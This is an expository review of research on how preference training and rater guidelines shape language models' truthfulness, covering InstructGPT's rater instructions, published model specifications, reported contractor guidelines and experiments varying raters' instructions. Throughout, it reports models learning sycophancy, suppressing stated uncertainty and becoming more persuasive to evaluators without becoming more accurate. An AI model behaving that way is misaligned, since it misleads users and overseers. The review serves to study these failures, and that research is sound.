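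These results complicate Cheng and colleagues' finding that agreement, but not tone, significantly affected ratings of advice. Raters can judge agreement and tone separately, but training a model towards one may also push it towards the other. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so models may have learnt this pattern from human writing. They also say that earlier preference training may have taught the models to put warmth before correctness.

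The experiment cannot show how large the effect would be under RLHF, because imitation training does not penalize a model for the new errors it makes, whereas raters could vote against a false answer if they noticed it.

### Expressing the right amount of confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. None of these four studies measured calibration directly, but in two of them preference training changed how often a model admitted uncertainty, raising the rate in one and lowering it in the other.

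InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, telling users that a simple question had no single answer when it had a fairly clear one. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result, and only later mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions partly caused this, because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model would then have learnt to reward it too.

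The shop assistant, by contrast, became less truthful after RLHF. When the table left the feature blank, the model should have expressed uncertainty, which it did in 62.3% of cases before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards. Liang and colleagues report that its multiple-choice probabilities did not deteriorate as much, so the model may have remained better calibrated internally than its answers suggested.

In both cases the amount of hedging moved in the direction the reward favoured. Neither result shows that feedback taught the model which answers to hedge. That is harder to teach because raters would have to know which answers were doubtful.

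TruthfulQA provides some evidence on whether preference training improves a model's judgment about when to decline to answer. One version of the test told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. By the automatic scores, GPT-3 still gave false answers 56% of the time. The largest model with preference training alone did so only 6% of the time, and it was not declining everything, since 59% of its answers were both true and informative. But the version mixed with text prediction, which OpenAI called InstructGPT, gave false answers 39% of the time, compared with 29% without the instruction to decline. These figures are only weak evidence that preference training helps, because the automatic scores overstated the gains elsewhere.

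Preference training can also affect the confidence of the people who read the answers. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, evaluators more often reported 100% confidence in a wrong answer after the model had trained on approval. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because evaluators knew that the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged them from choosing 50%, so these figures are not reliable as probabilities. Evaluators' confidence matched the programs' correctness better when the programming reward required all the tests to pass.

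### Why some training runs improved truthfulness

Only Wen and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the models, tasks and training method the same. Their results show that rewarding correctness can improve accuracy where rewarding apparent correctness does not. But developers can reward correctness directly only when they already have the right answers, and InstructGPT became more truthful without that kind of reward.

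One likely reason is that its raters could see many of the errors. A contractor judging a summary can compare it with the source text, and can recognize an absurd claim about pumpkins without checking it. But the customer in the shop had no access to the product table, and Wen and colleagues' reward for programs did not count failures outside the two easiest tests. If an error does not lower the reward, training does not discourage it, and may reward answers that sound better.

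The starting point also matters. GPT-3 made many errors that anyone would reject, so raters' feedback could correct a lot. Wen and colleagues began with models that had already learnt from good examples. As the obvious mistakes disappear, raters will miss a larger share of those that remain, and further training on the same kind of feedback may improve accuracy less and persuasiveness more. This would explain why the results for InstructGPT differ from those for the later models, although none of these studies followed a single model through both phases.

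InstructGPT's contractors were also told to consider truthfulness, whereas the shop assistant's training aimed at satisfaction. These studies cannot show how much the instructions contributed, because the models, the tasks and what the raters could see also differed.

The warmth experiment does not fit an explanation based on visible errors. Nobody rated the answers, and the rewritten replies were supposed to keep the facts of the originals. The models still became less accurate, though their scores on standard tests of knowledge mostly did not fall. Developers who reward warmth therefore need to test accuracy on prompts where the user is upset or mistaken, even if their raters check every fact.

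## What raters have been told to reward

OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to consider truthfulness, and the model they helped train became more truthful. The guidelines it gave them are unusually well documented, so they show in detail what OpenAI meant by a better answer.

People often confuse rater guidelines with behaviour specifications and system prompts. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how the finished model should act. A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to steer a trained model. Raters may never see either.

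### OpenAI's definition of a good answer in 2022

OpenAI's researchers wrote the InstructGPT guidelines and revised them throughout the project, sometimes because the wording was confusing and sometimes because they had changed their minds about what to measure. They published an excerpt from the version used in the final evaluations, where contractors judged the finished models and had to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless.

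Raters were told that a helpful output follows the user's intention, helps with the task, uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble. This definition did not reward agreement with the user.

The guidelines defined a truthful output as one that contained accurate information and did not mislead. A summary could not add details that were not in the source text, and an answer could not promote conspiracy theories. Contractors were also supposed to favour outputs that refuted a false premise. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, "It's not totally clear" was a bad answer because she never did.

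Raters were told to reward humility, an instruction that Ouyang and colleagues suspect led InstructGPT to hedge too much. The Clinton example limits this instruction by treating doubt about a settled fact as misleading rather than humble. By that standard, InstructGPT's answer about eating socks after meditating would have been misleading, because it began by claiming that the question had no clear answer.

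OpenAI defined a harmless output as one that caused no physical, psychological or social harm. Its examples included avoiding bad real-world advice, treating people with kindness and not using biased language against a group. Under a definition this broad, a false claim about a medicine is both untruthful and harmful, and a true statement can also be harmful if it hurts someone.

On most tasks, contractors had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could make an exception only if one output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law or lending. The knuckle prompt is a health question, so a contractor who knew the facts should have chosen the correction even if the agreeing answer seemed more helpful.

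OpenAI did not rank truthfulness and harmlessness against each other. If two outputs were about equally helpful but fell short in different ways, contractors had to give the lower rating to the one more likely to harm the end user. They could therefore rate a false but harmless output above an accurate one that might hurt the user. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that contractors consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This encourages raters to rely on their own tastes, though many people would want accurate answers from a customer assistant.

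### Different priorities during training

OpenAI told contractors labelling the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what Ouyang and colleagues "really care about". They explain that using any other order during training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. The model would have had to refuse some requests, and the right refusals depend on how a customer uses the model. It might also have learnt to refuse innocent requests.

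The reward model therefore learnt from judgements made under one set of priorities, and contractors evaluated the results under another. The excerpt that OpenAI published comes from the evaluation instructions, so it does not show exactly what contractors read while producing the training data. Coyne quotes from it to argue that contractors could not tell whose standards to apply. The argument fits the evaluation instructions, but the training instructions are the ones that affected the model, and OpenAI may have worded them differently.

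Inaccurate answers often fail to help, so putting helpfulness first need not favour them. The order of priorities matters when a false answer still looks useful. Suppose one reply is complete and well organised but includes an invented detail, while another is shorter and admits a gap. Under the training priorities, a contractor who found the complete reply more helpful overall should have chosen it despite the invented detail. Under the evaluation priorities, the contractor could choose it only if it was much more helpful, the invented detail was minor and the stakes were low. OpenAI also let the model produce dishonest text when a user asked for it.

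For the evaluations, contractors gave each output an overall quality score and separately marked whether it contained made-up information, whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant, and whether it expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. These labels kept accuracy separate from general approval, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings.

### How OpenAI chose and corrected its raters

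OpenAI screened candidate raters in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and outputs and ranked outputs by overall quality, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with the candidates on each task. Candidates also answered delicate prompts, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates reported the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The researchers chose raters subjectively, with rough cut-offs at 75% agreement and an average score of 6.

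Three of the four tests concerned sensitive content. None specifically tested whether a candidate could find a factual error, although the ranking test might have exposed someone who regularly preferred false answers. The published excerpt contains no instruction to look facts up. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip comparisons that required expertise they lacked. This kept out some uninformed judgments, but it also gave the reward model less training data on difficult questions.

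Ouyang and colleagues trained the contractors after hiring them and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They add that the contractors' preferences also depended on the instructions, on being paid and on who was paying them.

Agreement with the researchers is a reasonable test of a prospective rater's accuracy when the researchers know the facts, but if they share a misconception, the test favours candidates who also hold it. For most comparisons, OpenAI paid for a label from only one contractor, so there was usually no second label to reveal a mistake.

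The screening may not have changed the contractors' broad preferences much. A second group, which OpenAI hired without screening, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training contractors did. The researchers also divided the training contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Screened and unscreened raters might still have differed when the accurate answer was the less welcome one, because neither test examined those cases separately.

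### Anthropic's open question and DeepMind's rules

Anthropic took almost the opposite approach in the same year. According to Coyne, who quotes the company's 2022 paper, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not try to define the words. It chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of the conversations they wrote, without checking whether they agreed with researchers, and banned only a few for very poor work. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. They also discussed hard cases with crowdworkers on Slack, so their own views had some influence.

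Pooled ratings can be more accurate than individual ones when raters make different mistakes, but only if the raters are answering the same question. Asking which response is more "helpful" without defining the word does not ensure this, because one crowdworker may take it to mean correct and another encouraging. In the HH-RLHF data, which was collected this way, raters tended to vote against unwarranted challenges to the user but not against unwarranted agreement. The open wording may have contributed, though no experiment has isolated its effect in that dataset.

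DeepMind used narrower questions for Sparrow, a dialogue model that it also described in 2022. Raters judged whether an answer broke a particular rule from a set of 23. Coyne quotes two of the rules, one against threatening statements and one against offering financial advice. Raters also compared answers for general quality. Sparrow could display passages from a web search alongside factual claims, so raters could check a claim against the quoted evidence without searching for it, although the passage might be wrong.

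Votes on separate rules are easier to interpret than votes on an undefined quality, but an accurate answer can still break a rule. Suppose someone asks where to put their savings and the model replies that index funds usually charge lower fees than actively managed ones. This is true, but it may count as financial advice, and a rater who follows the guidelines would then have to mark it as a violation. DeepMind was understandably cautious, since a user could lose money on bad advice. However, training on that rule would discourage some accurate answers, even if the raters were better informed.

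Coyne considers both schemes examples of the evidence role, in which raters tell developers something they don't already know. This describes only part of Sparrow's process, because raters supplied evidence about whether an answer broke a rule, but DeepMind chose the rules. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, has a language model apply written principles to answers in place of human raters. Coyne makes a similar point about it, that principles specific enough to settle cases also carry some of their writers' preferences.

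### Published rules for current models

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is mainly for people, including employees, users and policymakers, and is not a full account of how the company trains its models. Even so, the October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. OpenAI uses the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, but the published text does not show how much of it raters see, or in what wording.

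Under the Spec, hints about what a user wants can change a model's tone, but only explicit instructions can override its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI does not want the model's factual position to "quietly drift based on vibes". If a user mentions believing that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, the model should still correct the belief, perhaps more gently. The model can write a speech defending the belief if the user asks for one.

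OpenAI strengthened its guidance on flattery in February 2025. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced a group of principles under the heading "Seek the truth together". Under the new wording, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, the model should behave like a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The Spec's rule on sycophancy is that the factual content of an answer should not change with how a user phrases a question. To avoid false balance, the 2025 editions also distinguish settled facts, such as the shape of the earth, from moral questions on which the model should describe the main views fairly.

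Later revisions to the Spec concern more difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe examples added in October 2025 in which the model acknowledges a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing an ungrounded belief. In August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, a problem it had already noticed in InstructGPT. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, records a larger revision in October 2026. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. The values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

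OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec. The Spec usually describes behaviour the company expects from its models within about three months, and training can accidentally teach the opposite. A rule against flattery is therefore good evidence that OpenAI does not want flattery, but weak evidence that its raters or reward models penalise it.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and explain that the document plays a crucial role in training. Claude itself uses the constitution to rank possible answers for training data, so for those rankings the constitution serves as rater guidelines for a language model.

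Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, lists high standards of honesty as part of the model's ethics. The constitution itself rules out even white lies, such as praising a disappointing gift to spare someone's feelings. It also asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when this means contradicting official scientific or government bodies. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinions to itself. Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people will not welcome it.

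Both companies tell their models to adapt their manner to the user while keeping the facts the same. This was hard in the warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, where training models on warmer replies also made them less accurate. The rule against false balance also requires judging when a question is settled. A person who disputes the consensus may see a refusal to present both sides as bias, and a written rule can't resolve that disagreement unless someone assesses the evidence.

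### Reported guidelines and workers' accounts

Journalists are the main source of information about what companies tell their contractors today. A leaked document is good evidence of what the instructions were. Interviews with workers are better evidence of the conditions in which people applied them, but workers may be mistaken about what a company was trying to achieve.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who built and trained the company's AI products. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. In one example, a chatbot tells someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals. The document classed this statement as obviously incorrect but acceptable, because no policy required information to be accurate.

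These standards set out what the chatbots were allowed to do, and Meta noted in them that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or preferable. Meta prohibited many other kinds of content, but a contractor who applied only this document would have had no reason to mark down the false medical claim. Other guidelines may have told raters to reward accuracy.

TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that the guidelines had changed for people who rated answers from Google's Gemini through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company. The earlier guidelines told raters to skip prompts that required specialist knowledge they lacked, much as OpenAI had told its contractors in 2022. The new ones required them to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of expertise. Google responded that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. The notes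 could help Google discount uninformed ratings of accuracy, but only if it keeps the notes with the ratings and uses them.

In interviews the Guardian published in September 2025, some of Google's raters said that their time limits were shrinking and that they were given medical tasks they had no training for. Their accounts don't show how common this was, but raters in that position have little chance to check facts, even if their guidelines require it.

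Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had used training materials to instruct the "tutors" who label data for its Grok chatbot to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Some workers said they thought the training favoured right-wing views. The materials are evidence that xAI asked tutors to look for one kind of political bias, but the workers' view of the training's overall effect is an interpretation. In a system prompt published in July 2025, xAI also instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. That instruction went to the model rather than the tutors, and the company could remove it without collecting new ratings.

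### One disputed fact, rated in different roles

Coyne's three roles help show the problem with simply asking raters which answer to a contested question is better. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election. Joe Biden won, but many Americans dispute it. Suppose raters compare an answer that says Biden won with one that calls the result disputed and declines to take a side. The table follows Coyne's recommendations and divides the evidence role in two, because people can supply evidence about the fact or about public opinion.

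| Role | Suitable raters | Question | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the company would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Correct it against the company's own labels |
| Evidence about the fact | People who know the election record or can check it | Given what you know, did Biden win? | Treat it as error and take the majority view |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Do most people believe that Biden won? | Keep the percentages |
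| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system say who won? | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

If the company's policy is to stay out of election disputes, raters who are applying its judgement should choose the evasive answer, even when they know who won. The company can always overrule them, because their job is to reproduce its view. High agreement among these raters shows that they understood the policy, but it is no evidence that the preferred answer is accurate.

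Coyne appeals to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem for evidence about the fact. If raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than a single rater, and larger groups are more reliable still. With 11 raters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. But on a question that most of the available raters get wrong, recruiting more of them makes the result worse. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. Political disputes also violate the assumption of independence, because people who trust the same sources tend to make the same mistakes.

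Suppose 65 of 100 people in a representative sample choose the answer that says Biden won. That percentage may be a good measure of public opinion, and it is the result needed if the question is what the public believes. But if developers use the votes to reward accuracy, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the true answer a lead of ln(65/35), or 0.62 points. If a panel familiar with the election record split 99 to 1 in favor of that answer, its lead would be 4.6 points. With the public's votes, the reward for the true answer would shrink as the misconception became more popular.

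Coyne recommends the authority role for this example. The question about the election has a factual answer, but Coyne argues that whether a widely used system should state it or refuse is also a question of democratic legitimacy. The raters would act as a "mini-legislature", and the company would have to agree in advance to be bound by their decision. The company could not screen them for agreement with its own views, because their authority comes from being representative. For this reason, Coyne calls mixing authority and extension "flatly inconsistent".

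One objection to letting a representative sample decide is that it might vote for the model not to answer, even when users ask a straightforward factual question. The vote could make that policy legitimate, but describing the result as uncertain would still be inaccurate. Developers could reduce the problem by having people who have checked the record determine who won, and asking the representative sample only whether the model should answer. This is close to Coyne's general proposal to collect ratings of different qualities through separate procedures. Coyne acknowledges that someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict.

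Existing schemes rarely fit a single role. InstructGPT's mostly fits extension, since its researchers selected contractors who agreed with them and openly described the preferences as their own. OpenAI now consults the public about the Model Spec, and in September 2025 it revised some wording on truth partly in response. But OpenAI staff approve the final text, so in Coyne's terms the public provides evidence about opinion but has no authority. Coyne warns that a company can appear to hand responsibility to raters or the public while still making the decisions itself.

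Coyne shows that the roles require different procedures, but leaves to future empirical research whether raters would vote differently if developers made the role clear.

### The political dispute over neutrality

Some critics believe that AI companies have told raters to put social acceptability ahead of facts. The InstructGPT guidelines give this view limited support. Under them, biased language counted as a harm, and a harmless falsehood could rank above a true answer that was more likely to hurt the user. But they also told contractors to reject outputs that went along with false premises, and to put truthfulness above helpfulness in the evaluations. A model's political lean is not proof that raters were told to favour socially acceptable answers, since Fulay and colleagues found a lean even in most of the reward models they had trained only on facts.

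The US government adopted a version of this criticism in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order sets two requirements for language models that federal agencies buy. Under the "truth-seeking" principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

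The order's examples of bias include both a factual error and a moral judgement. In one example, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. A rater with a history book could identify that error, so a truth-seeking rule applies directly. In another, a model said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Many people find that answer absurd, but it is a moral judgement that fact-checking can't settle, so whether it counts as biased depends on someone's idea of neutrality.

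Opponents of the order argue that its idea of neutrality is political. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that the government was using its purchasing power to push companies towards the administration's views. The order names only one ideology as an example, which gives this objection some force, although the neutrality principle also forbids developers to build in other partisan judgements. Supporters can reply that a government is entitled to refuse products that distort history, and that the truth-seeking principle mentions no party.

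The wider argument that neutral instructions carry values does not depend on this order. OpenAI makes a version of it when defending its Model Spec, writing that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on "inherently value-laden decision-making". Even an instruction to present both sides requires someone to decide which disputes have two reasonable sides. Choosing to prioritise accuracy also reflects a value, though the facts themselves do not.

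In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. The guidance relies largely on vendor documents, such as model descriptions and acceptable-use policies, and on a way for users to report outputs that break the rules. The order lets vendors disclose ideological judgements through system prompts, specifications, evaluations or other documentation. Rater guidelines could count as other documentation, but the order does not name them. An agency could therefore review a model's system prompt and published specification without learning what its raters had been told to reward.

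## Experiments that change the instructions

Instructions can affect training only if they change the votes that people or AI judges cast. Several researchers have varied the instructions and measured the effect on the votes, and two teams also trained language models on the results.

### One pair of answers, three instructions

On the knuckle prompt, answer A warmly agrees that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and answer B corrects the belief. The votes and scores in this example are invented.

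A hundred raters see the question "Which is more helpful?" Sixty choose answer A, which is kind and gives clear advice. Another hundred see "Which is more accurate? Check each claim." Ninety of them choose answer B because both of its claims are true, while A's claim about arthritis is false. A third group scores each answer out of 10 using a weighted rubric.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
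| Accuracy | 2 | 9 |
| Usefulness | 7 | 6 |
| Warmth | 9 | 3 |

If accuracy counts for 30% of the total, usefulness for 30% and warmth for 40%, A beats B by 6.3 to 5.7. Moving ten percentage points from warmth to accuracy makes B win by 6.3 to 5.6. With usefulness fixed at 30%, B overtakes A when the weight on accuracy reaches about 35%.

The last column shows the effect that Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts for a model that agreed with the user 30% of the time before training. The calculation assumes that β = 1, that all agreeing answers score the same as A, that all corrections score the same as B, and that the rubric totals are used directly as rewards.

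| Instruction | Winner | A's score minus B's | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | A | +0.405 | 39% |
| Which is more accurate? Check each claim | B | −2.197 | 5% |
| Rubric with 30% accuracy, 40% warmth | A | +0.6 | 44% |
| Rubric with 40% accuracy, 30% warmth | B | −0.7 | 18% |

The raters could have the same knowledge and tastes in every row. But the example assumes that they follow the instruction and can check the claims.

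### Asking people a different question

The clearest test of whether people follow such instructions comes from a driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of a vehicle's route across a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

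People can judge a stretch of driving by the points it collected (partial return) or by how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones available (regret). A detour to pick up a coin may collect more points in the short run but still be a bad decision, because it delays the vehicle in reaching its goal. The researchers compare this to a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was a mistake.

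Everyone learned the scoring rules first, so the groups had the same information about what was valuable. The researchers then tried to move some groups towards judging by points and others towards judging by decisions. They compared how well each standard predicted these groups' choices with how well it predicted a control group's.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards judging by points | Shift towards judging by decisions |
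|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each path | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate the figure | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small but significant | Small, not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Changing the question had less effect than teaching people a method, but the training did not always carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and those participants did report more trouble concentrating. The control group's choices were also fairly close to the regret standard to begin with, which left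 less room for improvement.

A question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the vehicle ended up, including by luck. The question significantly shifted choices towards judging the driver's decisions, with no significant shift towards the intended standard.

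The researchers also trained a reward function on the choices and checked whether it led to near-optimal driving. Changing the question generally helped. Teaching people to judge by points made the results worse, even though they followed the instruction, because the points in a short stretch don't always show clearly how valuable it is to reach the goal. Raters who follow a guideline closely can therefore still produce a poor training signal if the guideline asks for the wrong judgement.

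These experiments used sequential decision tasks rather than text comparisons, so nobody had to choose between a true answer and a kind one. Participants also knew the scoring rules, whereas raters often don't know the relevant facts. The groups were small, and the significance tests compared individual choices, so one person's habits could influence many data points. The results show that people with the same information can vote differently when the question changes, but not how much asking "Which is more accurate?" would change votes on a chatbot's answers.

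Raters may also judge answers differently depending on what they think their ratings are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. Guidelines that explain the purpose of the ratings could therefore change how people rate, even if the definition of a good answer stays the same.

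### Why raters disagree under shared instructions

A single set of instructions can leave raters a lot of discretion. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged the same pairs of answers. In MultiPref, four raters said which answer they preferred. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers set aside pairs on which every rater had only a slight preference or none. The remaining disagreements made up about 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

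The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely causes of each dispute. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
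| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, without saying how much detail they wanted. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. A guideline specifying a suitable length would probably reduce raters' disagreement over this pair without making either answer more accurate.

The classification depends on judgement. Three of the researchers compared their labels on 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate, at about 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters' own reasons could also differ from those the researchers inferred.

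Errors appear fairly low in the table, but raters may have missed them more often than this suggests, because the sample includes only pairs that raters disagreed about. If all four raters overlook a false claim and prefer the answer containing it, the pair is left out. When errors did divide raters, Zhang and colleagues suggest that some raters had not noticed them or had considered them less serious. Guidelines could settle how serious an error is, but a rater who hasn't noticed it also needs time and evidence to find it.

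Developers often reduce several raters' votes to the majority's choice before training a reward model, so a 60–40 split counts the same as a unanimous vote. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on combined ratings gave the two answers scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred each answer. Reward models trained on every individual vote still predicted similar preferences for disputed and undisputed pairs. When raters disagree because an instruction is unclear, a reward model can therefore learn to confidently reward one interpretation of it.

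### Clearer instructions and higher agreement

Better instructions can reduce such disagreement. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench*, a set of test questions for AI judges that evaluate answers about images. They hired experts at $250 an hour and had three judge each example. In early trials, some raters marked answers wrong over details that nobody could determine from the picture, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

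The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major, objective errors and to count serious omissions as errors. A one-line caption that said only "this is a photo of a person" could then fail even though it was true. After the change, all three raters agreed about correctness on 75% of answers, up from 61%. There was no disagreement about which answer was better in 75% of comparisons, up from 63%.

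These figures measure consistency between raters. Suppose three raters judge independently and each is right with probability q. Their chance of being unanimous is

q³ + (1 − q)³

A unanimity rate of 75% is equally consistent with raters who are each right 91% of the time and raters who are each right 9% of the time, because the formula counts three matching verdicts the same way whether they are correct or incorrect. Experts are unlikely to be wrong 91% of the time on ordinary questions, but raters who share a misconception can all be wrong on a particular one. Raters told always to choose the longer answer would agree almost perfectly, whether or not the longer answers were accurate.

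The revised instructions may well have improved accuracy, since they directed raters' attention to objective mistakes. They could also have raised agreement by telling raters to ignore some hard cases. Yasunaga and colleagues could not separate these effects because they had no independent record of which judgements of the long answers were right. They also compared successive trials rather than randomly assigned groups, so practice may have contributed to the rise in agreement. A fairer test would use answers with known errors and count how many raters found under each version of the instructions.

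### Detailed guidelines for AI judges

AI judges make it easy to repeat the same ratings under different instructions. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to score the same kinds of answers from 0 to 9 under six sets of instructions. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and used direct preference optimisation to train an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs. The prompts, the number of pairs and the training method stayed the same.

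With the simplest instruction, the judge scored one answer at a time. With the others, it was given two answers, and some of these instructions added a short scoring guide, a request for an explanation, or a list of questions specific to the task. The table gives the average over five benchmarks and the individual results for two of them, Arena-Hard and LiveBench. Arena-Hard uses an AI judge to compare answers to open-ended prompts, and LiveBench uses questions with checkable answers.

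| Instruction to the judge | Average | Arena-Hard | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before preference training | 34.03 | 13.8 | 24.3 |
| One answer, no guidelines | 43.45 | 33.8 | 26.4 |
| Two answers, no guidelines | 41.47 | 31.9 | 24.8 |
| Two answers, short scoring guide | 41.30 | 31.8 | 23.5 |
| Two answers, explanation | 41.75 | 32.7 | 23.8 |
| Two answers, guide and explanation | 41.23 | 31.9 | 22.9 |
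| Two answers, task-specific questions and explanation | 40.33 | 29.6 | 23.8 |

Adding the scoring guide made little difference, and the most detailed instructions gave the lowest average of the six. He and colleagues conclude that checklists can restrict a judge's view of overall quality and that simple prompts work better. Their key experiments gave consistent results with a different judge and a different set of prompts.

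The content of these guidelines limits what the result implies about accuracy. The scoring guide described the top band only as answers that excel "in all aspects", so the judge had no guidance on how to weigh truth against tone. For the detailed version, a small language model wrote four to seven questions about each prompt. The model's instructions emphasised whether an answer gave users what they had asked for and did not mention factual correctness. Answer A on the knuckle prompt could pass many such questions. The experiment is evidence against adding detail for its own sake, but it did not test a guideline that required the judge to verify each claim.

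The Arena-Hard score more than doubled with every version of the instructions, but on LiveBench, four of the six trained models scored slightly below the model they started from. The LiveBench differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them, but improvement on Arena-Hard's open-ended prompts did not guarantee more correct answers on LiveBench. None of the five benchmarks specifically measures whether a model agrees with users who are wrong.

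### Rubrics that discourage correction

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited preference data and also tested whether a rubric built around a pleasant-sounding value can teach a model to agree when it should not. They started with 3,602 values from a catalogue based on 308,210 real conversations between people and an AI, and deliberately looked for the riskiest ones.

Claude 4 Sonnet first rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. More than half of the values, including helpfulness, passed this screen. The researchers then selected 200 candidates based on this rating and how often each value occurred in conversations. For each candidate, Claude read 20 scenarios and predicted whether a judge devoted to that value would prefer the sycophantic answer. It predicted that the judge would do so in 55% of the scenarios for safety and in 90% for values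 such as empathy and supportiveness. The researchers chose 20 reasonably distinct values from the 50 ranked highest.

Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each one. The request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics discouraged correction. The best answers under the "supportiveness" rubric validated the user's views, and those under the "social harmony" rubric had to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The "customer focus" rubric penalised answers that put "abstract accuracy" above the user's experience.

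Each rubric had an opposite, which the researchers call the suppressed version. The suppressed version of the social harmony rubric rewarded "being right over being harmonious". Many suppressed versions explicitly told the judge to reward accurate corrections, rather than only removing a preference for kindness, so the experiment compared nearly opposite instructions.

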